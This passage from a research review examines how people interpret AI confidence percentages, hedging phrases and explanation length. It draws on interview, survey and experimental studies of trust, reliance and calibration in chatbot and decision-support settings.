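Several of the eight switched between readings during the same interview. Similarly, in the rain surveys, few Americans who chose the "days" answer on one question chose it again on a slightly different one. Some people may have no fixed idea of what the percentage means and work one out when an interviewer asks.

Some interviewees may have described confidence in terms of sources because of the mock-ups they were shown. One design had a pop-up explaining that the confidence rating came from the quality of the sources, and Warren and colleagues don't report whether people gave this description before or after they saw it. If the pop-up did influence them, that would be somewhat encouraging for developers, because it would mean that a short explanation can change how people read the figure. The interviewees often said that they expected to be able to find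 out how the AI had arrived at its score.

Most of the users preferred percentages to "high" and "low" because numbers seemed more exact. A few objected that a percentage is vague if nobody explains what it measures. Users often found "high confidence" enough for simple questions but wanted a number for complicated or consequential ones. The 17-year-old suggested that the chatbot could put the less certain parts of its reply in bold and ask users to fact-check them. For users who read 85% as the share of the reply that is accurate, the bold text would show where the other 15% might be.

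Another set of mock-ups labelled percentages as "confidence", "reliability" or "certainty" to learn how the wording affected people's interpretations. People might well have taken "reliability" to mean a track record and "certainty" to mean a conviction. But Warren and colleagues report no result for this comparison, so it can't add to the evidence from psychologists, who found small wording effects with human speakers.

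Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people, which is enough to show that a reading exists but not how common it is. All eight were under 30 and were reacting to pictures of someone else's medical question. Warren and colleagues quote one person for each of the source and double-checking readings, and nobody for the other two. No published study seems to have counted how many AI users hold each reading.

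### What 1,000 users want to know

In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. The polling company YouGov recruited the sample to match the US adult population in gender, age, race and education. The researchers didn't ask what a confidence figure means. The closest question was how important it would be, for ten kinds of topic, to know when a chatbot is *not* confident in its response. The share who considered this important was highest for health and medical advice (79%), followed by legal matters (77%) and financial planning (72%). It was 59% for everyday needs such as recipes, 58% for relationship and family advice, and 42% for role-playing and games.

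These answers show that respondents want warnings, but not necessarily percentages. The question also didn't define "confident", so someone who wants to know when a chatbot isn't confident about a medicine may want to hear that the answer is probably wrong, or that the chatbot couldn't find a source for it.

Asking the AI for a confidence rating was among the least common ways people in the survey verified a chatbot's responses, along with comparing several chatbots. Nearly everyone (94.7%) said they verified responses some of the time, while 39 people never did and 14 always did. The most common methods were looking for more information online, reviewing the sources the AI had given, and reading what other people had said about the topic.

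That doesn't have to contradict the 79%. Users have to think of asking for a rating, whereas a warning would appear automatically. Some may also doubt that a chatbot can judge its own answers, and a source gives them something to inspect. The survey can't separate these explanations. It does suggest that many users have had little practice interpreting confidence ratings, so their first impression of what the number means may matter a good deal.

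### Users' rules of thumb

People who have just used confidence figures on dozens of questions talk about them differently, mostly in terms of cutoffs. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) recruited 181 people online to answer 60 multiple-choice questions each, on subjects such as history and computer science. Many saw an AI's suggested answer with its confidence as a percentage. Afterwards they could write whether and how the figure had affected their choices.

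One person became "very skeptical" when the figure was below 50%. Another took anything below 45% as a reason to think through the question and try to remember relevant facts, but above 45% agreed with the AI almost automatically, apart from "some few cases". A third was hesitant at first but grew comfortable with anything above 40%. Others relied more on what they knew. One kept their own answer if they thought they knew it and the AI's confidence was low, and another wrote that when they had no idea, they "relied on the AI regardless".

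If the figure is the chance that the AI's answer is correct, the best policy is to compare it with one's own chance of being right, which is roughly what the last two people did. The questions had four options, so a pure guess would be right 25% of the time, and someone with no idea should accept an answer at 40% even though it is more likely wrong than right. Someone who is 70% sure of a different answer should reject the AI's answer at 60%, which is above all three cutoffs. Using a fixed cutoff of 45 or 50 reduces the percentage to the "high" or "low" label that most of the chatbot interviewees had thought less precise. A fixed cutoff is more defensible when a low figure only prompts the user to think harder, as it did for the person who used 45.

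Such cutoffs would be dangerous for the painkiller question, because an answer given with 85% confidence would pass all of them and still be worth checking. In the experiment, a mistake cost people at most a little bonus money. They also learned after each question whether they had been right, so they could adjust their cutoffs, which someone asking a chatbot about medication usually can't do.

The comments are also only a selection. Kapoor and colleagues don't say how many people used a cutoff or what kind of figures each commenter had seen. One group saw percentages drawn at random between 0 and 100, so some of these rules may have been responses to meaningless numbers. The comments are even weaker evidence of what people thought the figure meant, because a person could use a cutoff of 45 with any of the readings.

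### Fact-checkers and intelligence officials

Even professional fact-checkers can be unsure what a confidence score means. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers from countries including Poland, Ukraine, Nigeria and India. Some used tools that detect AI-generated images, audio or text and return a verdict with a score, such as "likely to contain AI-generated content" at 99.9%. Four of the ten didn't understand how AI tools calculated such scores or how to interpret them. One asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" The chatbot mock-ups were unlikely to prompt that question, because 85% and 30% are so far apart that under almost any interpretation the first is good and the second is bad.

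A Polish fact-checker treated the figure as a grade for the evidence ("this is 70% good data") and said that a figure alone would make him more skeptical. He would rather have the AI explain that it was only 70% sure because, for example, a key report's author had often had papers retracted. His reading differs from that of the chatbot users who took the figure to measure how closely a reply follows its source, since a reply can follow a bad source perfectly. *Show Me the Work* also distinguishes a model's confidence from the quality of the evidence behind its verdict.

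Another fact-checker, in India, had been about 50% sure that something was AI-generated and felt more confident when a tool agreed. The fact-checker was using the tool as a second opinion, which doesn't require knowing exactly what its percentage refers to. Five of the ten cross-checked verdicts, for instance by running the same item through several tools. This is a sensible way to handle unexplained scores, although tools trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

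British intelligence analysts use the standard terms of the Probability Yardstick to express how likely something is, and a separate Analytical Confidence Rating to express how solid the basis for that judgment is. An analyst can therefore call an event very likely while admitting that the evidence is thin, whereas "90% confident" combines the two judgments in one figure. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter et al., 2024) examines how AI results should fit into this system. It draws on interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts and other officials, followed by an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to invented AI outputs about a threat to an election.

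All 16 officials were uncomfortable with the uncertainty of models whose workings they couldn't interpret, and they wanted other intelligence to corroborate the results. A minority also asked how the system had been used before and how its developers had tested it. In one of the earlier interviews, a government participant said that a record of past uses can help analysts judge a model's accuracy.

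Hughes and colleagues propose making the record part of the figure itself. Analysts would summarize a model's technical measures as two qualities, accuracy and consistency over time, and combine them into one "statistical confidence" rating. The single rating would not show whether a low score came from frequent errors or erratic performance, but the analysts would know, and would take it into account when choosing the standard terms for the final report. Senior officials would then not have to interpret the AI's figure, whereas someone using a chatbot at home has to do so without an analyst's help.

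## Experiments that change how AI confidence is worded or shown

People may use a confidence figure sensibly without being able to explain it, or explain it well and then ignore it. Some researchers therefore vary how an AI's confidence is worded or displayed and compare how people respond.

*Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models* (Zukerman and Maruf, 2024) made the most direct comparison between a confidence figure and a track record. In the experiment, 86 online participants imagined a retirement village that had bought an AI to predict which residents were at risk of coronary heart disease. Each participant read about four residents, such as a 76-year-old woman who smokes ten cigarettes a day. For each one, they guessed the outcome, saw the AI's prediction with a short explanation, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to accept it. They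 then saw a statement of the AI's confidence and rated the prediction again.

One group of 29 people read how confident the AI was in its prediction, for example "90% confident". A second group of 28 read this along with the record behind it: of 200 residents with the same age, blood pressure and triglycerides (a blood fat), the AI had correctly predicted that 180 were at risk. A third group of 29 saw the confidence statement alone, and then saw it with the record.

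In the two separate groups, acceptance rose by an average of 0.15 points after the confidence statement and 0.10 after the record. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.713), but with only 57 people, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 0.25 points. The percentage had a much larger effect. Across both groups, a stated 90% raised acceptance by 0.50 points and a stated 65% lowered it by 0.25.

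The 29 people who saw both forms strongly preferred the record. In 116 comparisons, they said the record made the AI's explanation more complete 90 times, versus 14 for the confidence statement, and that it better helped them decide whether to accept the prediction 90 times, versus 10. Their acceptance rose slightly after the record and fell slightly after the confidence statement, but the difference wasn't quite significant (p = 0.061). The preference is hard to interpret because the record always came second, was longer, and included everything in the confidence statement. Participants may just have wanted more information.

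A bigger problem is that both versions mentioned confidence and a record. The confidence statement began "Based on its past performance", and the record version repeated the words "90% confident". The experiment therefore shows that adding detail to a track-record claim hardly changes acceptance, but not whether someone who reads only "90% confident" thinks of a record at all. A cleaner test would show one group only that phrase, another only the record of 180 correct predictions out of 200, and a third a statement about how thoroughly the AI had checked.

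People were less willing to accept the AI's prediction when they saw the lower figure, 65%, than when they saw no figure, even though a 65% chance of being right makes a prediction nearly twice as likely as the alternative when there are only two possible outcomes. This suggests that, without a figure, they had assumed the AI was more likely than that to be right. If so, an interface that hides its lower figures would leave users too trusting of the answers they should check.

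### How much the size of the record matters

Zukerman and Maruf also varied the number of past cases in the record. To avoid tiring people, they used only four of the eight possible combinations:

| AI's prediction | Stated confidence | Past cases in the record |
|---|---|---|
| At risk | 90% | 200 |
| At risk | 65% | 20 |
| Not at risk | 65% | 200 |
| Not at risk | 90% | 20 |

In the group that saw only the record version, acceptance rose by 0.43 points after a record of 200 cases and fell by 0.23 points after a record of 20. People have good reason to trust the longer record more. If an AI has been right 18 times out of 20, its long-run accuracy could plausibly be from 70% to 97%. With 180 out of 200, the range is about 85–93%.

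But people may have reacted more strongly to the percentage when the AI predicted heart disease than when it predicted good health. Given the four combinations used, the two scenarios with 200 cases would then have a higher average than the two with 20, even if nobody had noticed the size of the record. The confidence-only group saw the same four scenarios without record sizes, so comparing the same pairs of scenarios in that group would help settle the matter, but Zukerman and Maruf don't report this comparison. Among the people who saw both forms, the size of the record made no significant difference.

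### Confidence in one answer and accuracy overall

A record of "residents like you" is more specific than the AI's accuracy over all answers but less specific than its confidence in a single answer, both of which are more common figures. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, tested the effect of stating overall accuracy on 281 people who had to approve or reject ten loan applications. For each application, participants made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and decided again. One group saw only the recommendation, and another was also told that the AI was 75% accurate. A third group was told the accuracy along with a comparison, such as that a five-day weather forecast is about as reliable.

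Stating the AI's accuracy did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its recommendation. Their final decisions were right 54% of the time without the figure and 55% with it. The AI was right on seven of the ten applications, so always following it would have scored 70%.

Difficulty with percentages probably doesn't explain how much people relied on the AI. People's comfort with numbers had no significant effect on their reliance, and 14 of the 57 people who disliked the comparisons said the percentage was enough for them. The comparisons seem to have made people's decisions worse, as those who saw them were right only 48% of the time. One participant distrusted the AI because it was compared to weather forecasts, which they thought were usually wrong. Others were told that the AI was as reliable as French trains are punctual, but didn't know how punctual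 French trains are. People may also have overestimated their own ability to judge loans, as He and colleagues suspect, although the experiment didn't test this directly. In a pilot study, 20 people without AI advice averaged 43% accuracy.

A stated 75% may also be too low to have an effect. He and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people predicted whether someone would want to see a date again. Telling them the AI was 60% or 70% accurate made no difference compared with giving no figure. A stated accuracy of 90% or 95% raised agreement with the AI, but only from about 75% to about 80%.

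An overall accuracy of 60% or 70% did not change people's reliance, while 65% confidence in a single prediction made people less willing to accept it. One possible reason is that a low figure for a single answer gives people reason to doubt it, whereas an overall figure applies equally to every answer. But the experiments also used different tasks, and one measured ratings while the other measured decisions.

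Unlike an overall figure, a figure for each answer can help people decide which recommendations to reject. According to He and colleagues, one earlier study found that people switched to the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was high than when it was low or not shown. Another found that adding confidence scores did not make the AI's users more accurate.

An interface could show a confidence figure and an accuracy figure together, such as "90% confident" next to "correct 75% of the time". Users who read the 90% as a track record may think the figures contradict each other, unless the interface explains that they cover different sets of answers. Those who read it as the chance that this answer is right may find the figures easier to combine, but would still have to decide whether to believe the 90% from an AI with a 75% record.

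### Percentages compared with labels and sources

Most of the online participants Warren and colleagues interviewed said they preferred percentages to "high" and "low". The researchers then ran a much larger experiment in June 2025, and percentages received the lowest trust ratings. Each of 5,151 American adults looked at one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half the versions contained a wrong answer, such as advice to water the plant every day or a starting dose five times too high.

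Some screenshots had no indication of how reliable the answer was. Others had one of the following:

- a small "high" or "low" confidence label
- the same information in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons showing the sources
- source icons with a sentence in the reply that expressed confidence or doubt

Before learning whether the answer was right, people trusted the chatbot most when they saw the small label, followed by the source icons. Both led to significantly more trust than percentages, but only by about 0.13 and 0.16 of a standard deviation. Trust was not significantly lower with percentages than with nothing shown. Lower trust isn't necessarily a bad result, since the chatbot was wrong in half of the versions.

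These averages combine high and low confidence. The word "low" is vague, but a user who reads 30% as a probability will conclude that the answer is more likely wrong than right, which may have lowered the average for percentages. The source icons had no low version. An assistant that mostly displays figures around 90% might therefore get a different result.

Surprisingly, the level of confidence had little effect on how accurate people thought the answers were. Across the four formats that had a high and a low version, people gave the high-confidence answers an average accuracy rating of 3.77 out of 5, and the low-confidence answers 3.62. The difference of 0.15 points is less than 4% of the distance between "completely inaccurate" and "completely accurate". The difference didn't vary significantly between formats, so there is no sign that changing 30% to 85% affected ratings much more than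 changing "low" to "high".

If people had believed the percentages, the ratings should have been much further apart, whether they took 30% to mean the chance that the answer was correct or the share of it that was accurate. Many of them may not have noticed the indicator, or may have relied on the text of the answer instead. The text didn't help them much, though, since they rated correct answers 3.78 and incorrect ones 3.63, a difference about as small as the one between high and low confidence.

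Warren and colleagues then told all participants whether the chatbot had been right, which had a very large effect on trust and erased the differences between the formats. Trust fell more among people who had seen high confidence than among those who had seen low confidence, perhaps partly because it had started higher. The researchers see this as a reason for chatbots to be cautious about claiming high confidence. However, their participants saw only one answer and had no decision to make. Someone choosing whether to take a drug might consider the 30% much more carefully.

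### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people to answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Participants could search the internet, and most also saw replies with links from an AI search engine. The AI got four of the questions right and four wrong. For one group, half of the AI's replies began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". For another group, half began with an impersonal version, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which replies would express doubt, so the phrases did not indicate which answers were wrong.

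| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct answers | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | Willingness to use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% | 74% | – | – |
| AI without doubts | 81% | 64% | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| AI with "I'm not sure" | 75% | 73% | 3.66 | 2.91 |
| AI with "It's not clear" | 78% | 68% | 3.80 | 3.36 |

People who saw the first-person doubts differed significantly from those who saw no doubts on all four measures. They agreed with the AI less often and got more answers right. The impersonal version had no significant effect on any of the four measures. However, the two versions differed significantly from each other only in how willing people were to use the AI, so the results don't clearly show that first-person wording is a stronger warning than impersonal wording.

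Comparing replies within each group makes that conclusion even less certain. People who saw the impersonal version agreed with 85% of the replies that expressed no doubt and 71% of those that did. In the first-person group, agreement fell only from 80% to 73%, which wasn't significant. The clearest effect of "I'm not sure" was that people found the AI less appealing. This fits the finding that people trust human speakers more when they say "it is uncertain" than when they say "I am uncertain".

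The wording also affected where people thought the doubt came from. In the first-person group, 21% blamed the AI's limitations, compared with 7% in the impersonal group. People in the impersonal group more often said that the AI had found conflicting or unreliable information, or that the question was hard (52%, compared with 41% in the first-person group). Psychologists found something similar for human speakers, where "I" drew attention to the speaker's opinion and "it" to the facts.

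Random expressions of doubt made people more accurate by making them more careful, which was likely to help because the AI was wrong half the time. On questions where the AI was wrong, first-person doubt raised the share of correct answers from 44% to 52%. Where the AI was right, it lowered the share from 92% to 89%. If people reacted the same way to a better assistant, random doubt would reduce overall accuracy once the assistant was right more than about 74% of the time. Impersonal wording had larger effects in both directions, and its threshold would be about 57%. These are rough calculations from an exploratory analysis, and an assistant that expressed doubt mainly when it was wrong would do much better.

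The experiment also shows why researchers shouldn't rely on self-reports. Participants clicked a link for about a third of the questions, but said they had based their answer on reading the linked sources for roughly two-thirds. Some may have counted reading the titles as reading the sources. One participant assumed the AI was right if a link's title agreed with it.

Microsoft's design guidance page *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* cites this experiment as support for first-person expressions of uncertainty. Its first example is "I am 60% confident that…", but Kim and colleagues didn't test any wording with a number. They chose words over numbers because earlier research had found that people often prefer words and find them more intuitive. A stated 60% might well work as a warning, as 65% did in the heart disease experiment, but 90% would probably have the opposite effect. Kim and colleagues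 warn that first-person expressions of *confidence* could make people rely on an AI too much. Microsoft advises developers to test such phrases on their own users, because attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire.

### One score for a reply or a score for each part

All of these experiments attached a single statement of confidence to a whole answer, but a long reply may be reliable in some places and wrong in others. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detailed scores help. They adapted the medical task from Kim and colleagues for 192 people, and again the AI was right on half of the eight questions. A quarter of the participants saw no scores. The others saw the AI's uncertainty in one of three ways:

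- **For the whole reply:** a bar with a red section that grew with the AI's uncertainty, based on a figure the model gave when asked.
- **For each reasoning step:** a diagram that linked the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with its own score.
- **For each word:** red shading that became darker as the probability the model had assigned to the word fell.

None of the three displays significantly improved accuracy, which was 62% to 65% with scores and 66% without them. But people who saw scores for each word agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no scores (73% against 67%). People who saw the diagram didn't agree more often, but they checked the AI's answers less, clicking links on 32% of questions instead of 56% and searching the web on 25% instead of 34%.

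Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without looking elsewhere. Participants may have felt that it did, and one said there was no need to verify because the AI had summarized the key information. But every score in the diagram came from the same AI that gave the answer. A claim and its supporting arguments can all be wrong together, and only an outside source is likely to reveal it. People checked less with the diagram, even though it made them less confident in their own final answers.

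The word scores may have raised agreement because they reflected how predictable each word was, not whether the statement was true. Most words in a fluent reply are fairly predictable, so a user may see a mostly unshaded page and find it reassuring. Some participants used the shading to decide what to check, but on average it didn't significantly change how much people checked.

People who saw the single score reported searching the internet for about half of the questions the AI got wrong and about four in ten of those it got right. The group without scores showed no significant difference between the two. The single score may have helped people decide which answers to check, even if checking didn't make them more accurate. The questions were hard enough that one participant who described verifying carefully and feeling very confident got only half of them right.

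It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the level of detail, because the three displays also looked very different, and the word scores came from token probabilities while the model wrote the figures for the other two. The researchers argue that, in practice, each level of detail needs its own method and display. That is reasonable for comparing realistic designs, but a diagram with better scores, or a less reassuring way of marking words, might have produced different results.

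Scores for parts also give users a new way to misinterpret confidence. If a conclusion depends on five independent steps that each have a 90% chance of being correct, the chance that all five are correct is only 59%. A user who sees "90%" five times may easily think the conclusion is 90% certain.

### Explaining where the doubt comes from

Adding more scores doesn't tell users why the AI is uncertain, and many people supply their own reason. Of the 186 people who saw expressions of doubt in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 102 thought the AI had been unable to answer the question properly, for example because it had found no answer or its sources conflicted. The researchers had assigned the doubts at random. A few people thought the AI was avoiding liability or trying to seem more human, which would give them less reason to check the answer.

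An assistant could give the reason for its level of confidence. For the painkiller question, it might explain that two medical websites agree on the adult dose but a third gives a lower limit for people with liver disease. The user would then know what to check, which they couldn't learn from "90% confident".

Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, developed a method that helps a language model explain its uncertainty when fact-checking a claim. The method finds passages that agree or conflict, both between the claim and the evidence and between different pieces of evidence, and uses them to guide the model's explanation. The researchers tested it with three language models on two fact-checking datasets. Human raters found the explanations more helpful, more informative, less repetitive and more consistent with the evidence than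 ones the models wrote without this guidance.

The raters compared explanations with other explanations, so their preference doesn't show that either kind works better than a percentage or leads to better decisions. The heart disease experiment is a reason for caution, since the people who saw both statements greatly preferred the more detailed one but were hardly more willing to accept the AI's predictions after reading it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats these as separate questions. An explanation can be easy to understand without helping people reach their goals, and persuasive without reflecting how the model arrived at its answer. For example, an assistant might point to a real disagreement between two websites even though its low confidence came from something else.

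## The gap between model confidence and perceived confidence, and the effect of explanation length

Most AI answers come without a confidence figure, so users must judge from the text how likely an answer is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues measured how well they do this by comparing people's estimates with the model's own probabilities and with the correct answers. Their university, UC Irvine (2025), presented the findings as some of the first on how language models communicate uncertainty.

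### Judging an answer by its explanation

In the two main experiments, 301 people in the United States each judged an AI's answers to 40 questions. Some got multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large set of high-school to professional-level exam questions, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others got trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini, usually in two words. Participants read each answer and the model's written text about it, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. They never saw the model's own probabilities, which the researchers took from the probabilities it assigned to the option letters for the multiple-choice questions and from P(True) for the trivia.

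In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models wrote by default.

| | GPT-3.5, multiple choice | PaLM 2, multiple choice | GPT-4o, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (AUC), model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Discrimination (AUC), people | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.592 |
| Calibration error (ECE), model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error (ECE), people | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |

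The models separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, while people scored only slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The true gap may be a little smaller, because the formula printed in the paper gives no credit for ties. If the researchers applied it literally, it would have lowered people's scores more than the models', since people tend to choose round numbers and so produce more ties than a model whose probabilities have many decimals.

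Calibration depended much more on the type of question. On the multiple-choice questions, people's estimates were off by an average of 26 to 29 percentage points, mostly because they were too high, while the models' own confidence was off by 10 to 15. On the trivia questions, people's estimates were off by 17 points and GPT-4o's confidence by 14, so there was hardly any calibration gap.

That small gap does not show that GPT-4o was mostly underconfident about its trivia answers. Steyvers and colleagues also calculated an overconfidence error, which counts only cases where confidence exceeds accuracy. It was 0.008 for GPT-4o and 0.084 for the people judging it, compared with 0.220 and 0.229 for the people judging the other two models. The people judging GPT-4o were therefore overconfident about some trivia answers, but probably underrated others. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that users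 consistently overestimate AI accuracy, and most of the support for this comes from the multiple-choice questions.

Participants had little besides the text to help them judge the AI's answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose their own answer after reading the AI's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the AI was right 39% of the time. People who thought they knew a topic well were not clearly better at spotting GPT-3.5's mistakes (an AUC of 0.600, against 0.579 for the others). Their situation resembles that of someone asking about a painkiller dose they don't know, but is less like that of a programmer asking about code they can read and run.

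### Longer explanations, higher estimates

For the second experiment, the researchers had the models write nine kinds of reply, combining three levels of confidence with three lengths. Each reply began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Long replies had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest had a median of 9 words and contained only the answer and the confidence phrase. The 179 participants saw each question in just one version, and across participants each question appeared about equally often in all nine, so they could not tell from the wording or the length whether an answer was right.

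The wording had a strong effect. People gave "sure" replies higher estimates than "somewhat sure" ones, and those higher estimates than "not sure" ones, for every model. Length also raised the estimates. For short explanations compared with none, the Bayes factor was above 100, meaning that the data were over 100 times as probable if length made a difference as if it didn't. For long explanations compared with short ones it was 25. (A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect.)

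Long explanations, of about 100 words, didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People's AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the confidence phrase alone, and the evidence moderately favored no difference. The phrase was assigned at random, so people who saw only the phrase had to rely on what they already knew.

But the long and short replies also differed in content. To get a "not sure" reply, the researchers asked the model to explain why it was not sure. One question was about two carts that collide and stick together. GPT-3.5's long "not sure" reply gives a reason to doubt that the carts move in the same direction, but ends by supporting its answer that they have the same velocity. The short version gives only a reason for doubt and then names a different option as correct. A reader would reasonably have more confidence in the answer after the long reply. This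 is only one example, but it shows that the content of the longer replies could have caused some of the length effect.

Other studies have found that explanations can raise users' confidence more than their understanding. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how language models would answer follow-up questions. Seeing a model's explanation of its first answer raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes one chatbot test in which all the evaluators associated the amount of text with the quality of the answer.

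### Effort, evidence or easy reading

Readers could trust a longer explanation more for at least three reasons. They may think the AI put more work into it, believe it contains more evidence, or find it easier to follow than a terse one and mistake that ease for accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people processed the text shallowly and used its length as a cue, which is compatible with all three reasons.

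The results of one experiment with visible AI reasoning are hard to explain by the amount of text alone. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people decide whether to hire candidates whose qualities were rated from 1 to 5. Participants made a decision, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and decided again. One group saw no reasoning, another saw one line of reasoning, and a third saw three lines of reasoning that all led to the same recommendation. In the second half, participants also saw each candidate's personality rating, which they knew the AI lacked.

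| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, same information | Agreement with the AI, people know more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% |
| One line of reasoning | 90.0% | 81.3% |
| Three lines of reasoning | 90.7% | 81.7% |

People agreed with the longest version no more than with the brief one, even though it gave more reasons and showed the AI working for longer. Seeing any reasoning at all mattered, though, and it did harm when people knew more than the AI. Learning the personality ratings raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points among people who saw no reasoning, but by only 15.0 points among those who saw three lines of it.

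This doesn't directly contradict Steyvers and colleagues, who asked participants for a probability, because someone's estimate can rise from 80% to 90% without changing whether they follow the advice. Their evidence was also stronger for adding a short explanation than for lengthening one, so the effect of length may level off fairly early.

Researchers can test the effort explanation by changing how hard the AI seems to work without changing what it writes. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people did writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o and waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for each reply to begin. Those who waited 2 seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful and less useful. Many participants took the longer delays as a sign that the AI was deliberating, although some long waits caused frustration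 or doubts about its reliability. Longer explanations could also make replies seem more thoughtful, but that would not necessarily make them seem more likely to be correct.

Evidence from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors vote on answers from two anonymous chatbots, is closer to a judgment of correctness. Since March 2026 the site has sometimes shown a stored answer all at once instead of having the model write a new one on screen. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found 265 texts that visitors had seen both ways. On average, the same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. Voters also called the instant version superficial or incorrect more often.

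People may have thought that less work went into the instant answers, or they may have found text harder to read when it appeared all at once than when it streamed at a comfortable pace. Chen, Zhu and Zheng say that votes can't separate these explanations. However, they found no detectable advantage for slower streams, and any gain from doubling the wait was at most about 1.4 percentage points. If people were rewarding the time an AI spends, slower answers should have done better.

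If readers take length as evidence, the quality of the reasons should matter too. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high-school graduates who mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

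| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

The paper's conclusion is that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only arguments for *and* against help people tell the difference. The results in the table support this less clearly. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points without raising acceptance of wrong ones, so it helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as well as the two-sided arguments did. Each group had only 25 people, and each percentage comes from about 100 judgments, so differences of a few points could easily be chance. If the pattern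 is real, people with some background in a subject can get more from a long explanation than the participants did in the MMLU and trivia experiments.

Even so, the full reasoning did not reassure everyone. In 56.5% of cases, participants found that it helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, and they accepted 87% of those answers. When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted only 36%. People may have trusted reasoning that they could follow, or judged reasoning helpful because they already agreed with it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of flawed chains of reasoning, gives some support to the second possibility. People's trust depended more on whether they agreed with the model's verdict than on whether its reasoning was sound. When a step was missing, some assumed that it was too obvious to mention, which suggests that they weren't keeping close track of how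 much evidence the explanation contained.

Some evidence also suggests that ease of reading affects how people judge answers. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), people compared pairs of answers from AI systems that look up documents, and many preferred the objectively worse answer when it was clearer, more detailed or more practical. *ReTrace* (2025) turned a model's long reasoning into diagrams. Most participants who commented linked their trust to understanding the reasoning better, but some became more doubtful when they saw the model repeatedly checking itself. If readers valued length only as a sign of effort, those checks should have reassured them.

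None of these experiments isolates length. A better one would give every group the same answer, such as a painkiller dose, with different additions, and ask for the probability that the answer is correct. One group would read three sentences about what the drug treats, which add length but no evidence for the dose. A second would read three sentences of the same total length about what different leaflets recommend, which add evidence. A third could see only the answer and a note that the AI had spent two minutes on it, and a fourth could read the leaflet evidence in clumsy sentences. If the first addition raised people's estimates as much as the second, readers would not be responding to evidence.

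### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Since people responded to "sure" and "not sure", an assistant could use these phrases to convey its model confidence. Steyvers and colleagues estimated how much this would help but didn't test it on new participants. Their participants saw every phrase equally often at all levels of model confidence, although UC Irvine's announcement describes the phrases as linked to the model's internal confidence. The researchers created that link afterwards by choosing which responses to keep.

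For GPT-3.5, the researchers matched "not sure" to a model confidence of up to 65%, "somewhat sure" to 65–75%, and "sure" to anything higher. For example, if the model was 70% confident in an answer, they kept only the estimates of people who had seen the "somewhat sure" version. They then recalculated both measures from the remaining estimates.

People's AUC was higher than with the default explanations for all three models. It rose from 0.589 to 0.694 for GPT-3.5 (closing about two-thirds of the discrimination gap), from 0.602 to 0.652 for PaLM 2 (about one-third), and from 0.592 to 0.689 for GPT-4o (about half). Their calibration error fell from 0.264 to 0.150 for GPT-3.5, from 0.291 to 0.225 for PaLM 2, and from 0.165 to 0.111 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's own calibration error was 0.141, so on the trivia questions people's estimates would have been better calibrated than the model's.

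These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the cutoffs that gave the best results on the same data. When they tried all the other cutoffs for GPT-3.5, the average AUC was 0.649 and the average calibration error was 0.203. Both were still better than with the default explanations, but only 52% of the cutoff combinations gave at least moderate evidence of better discrimination.

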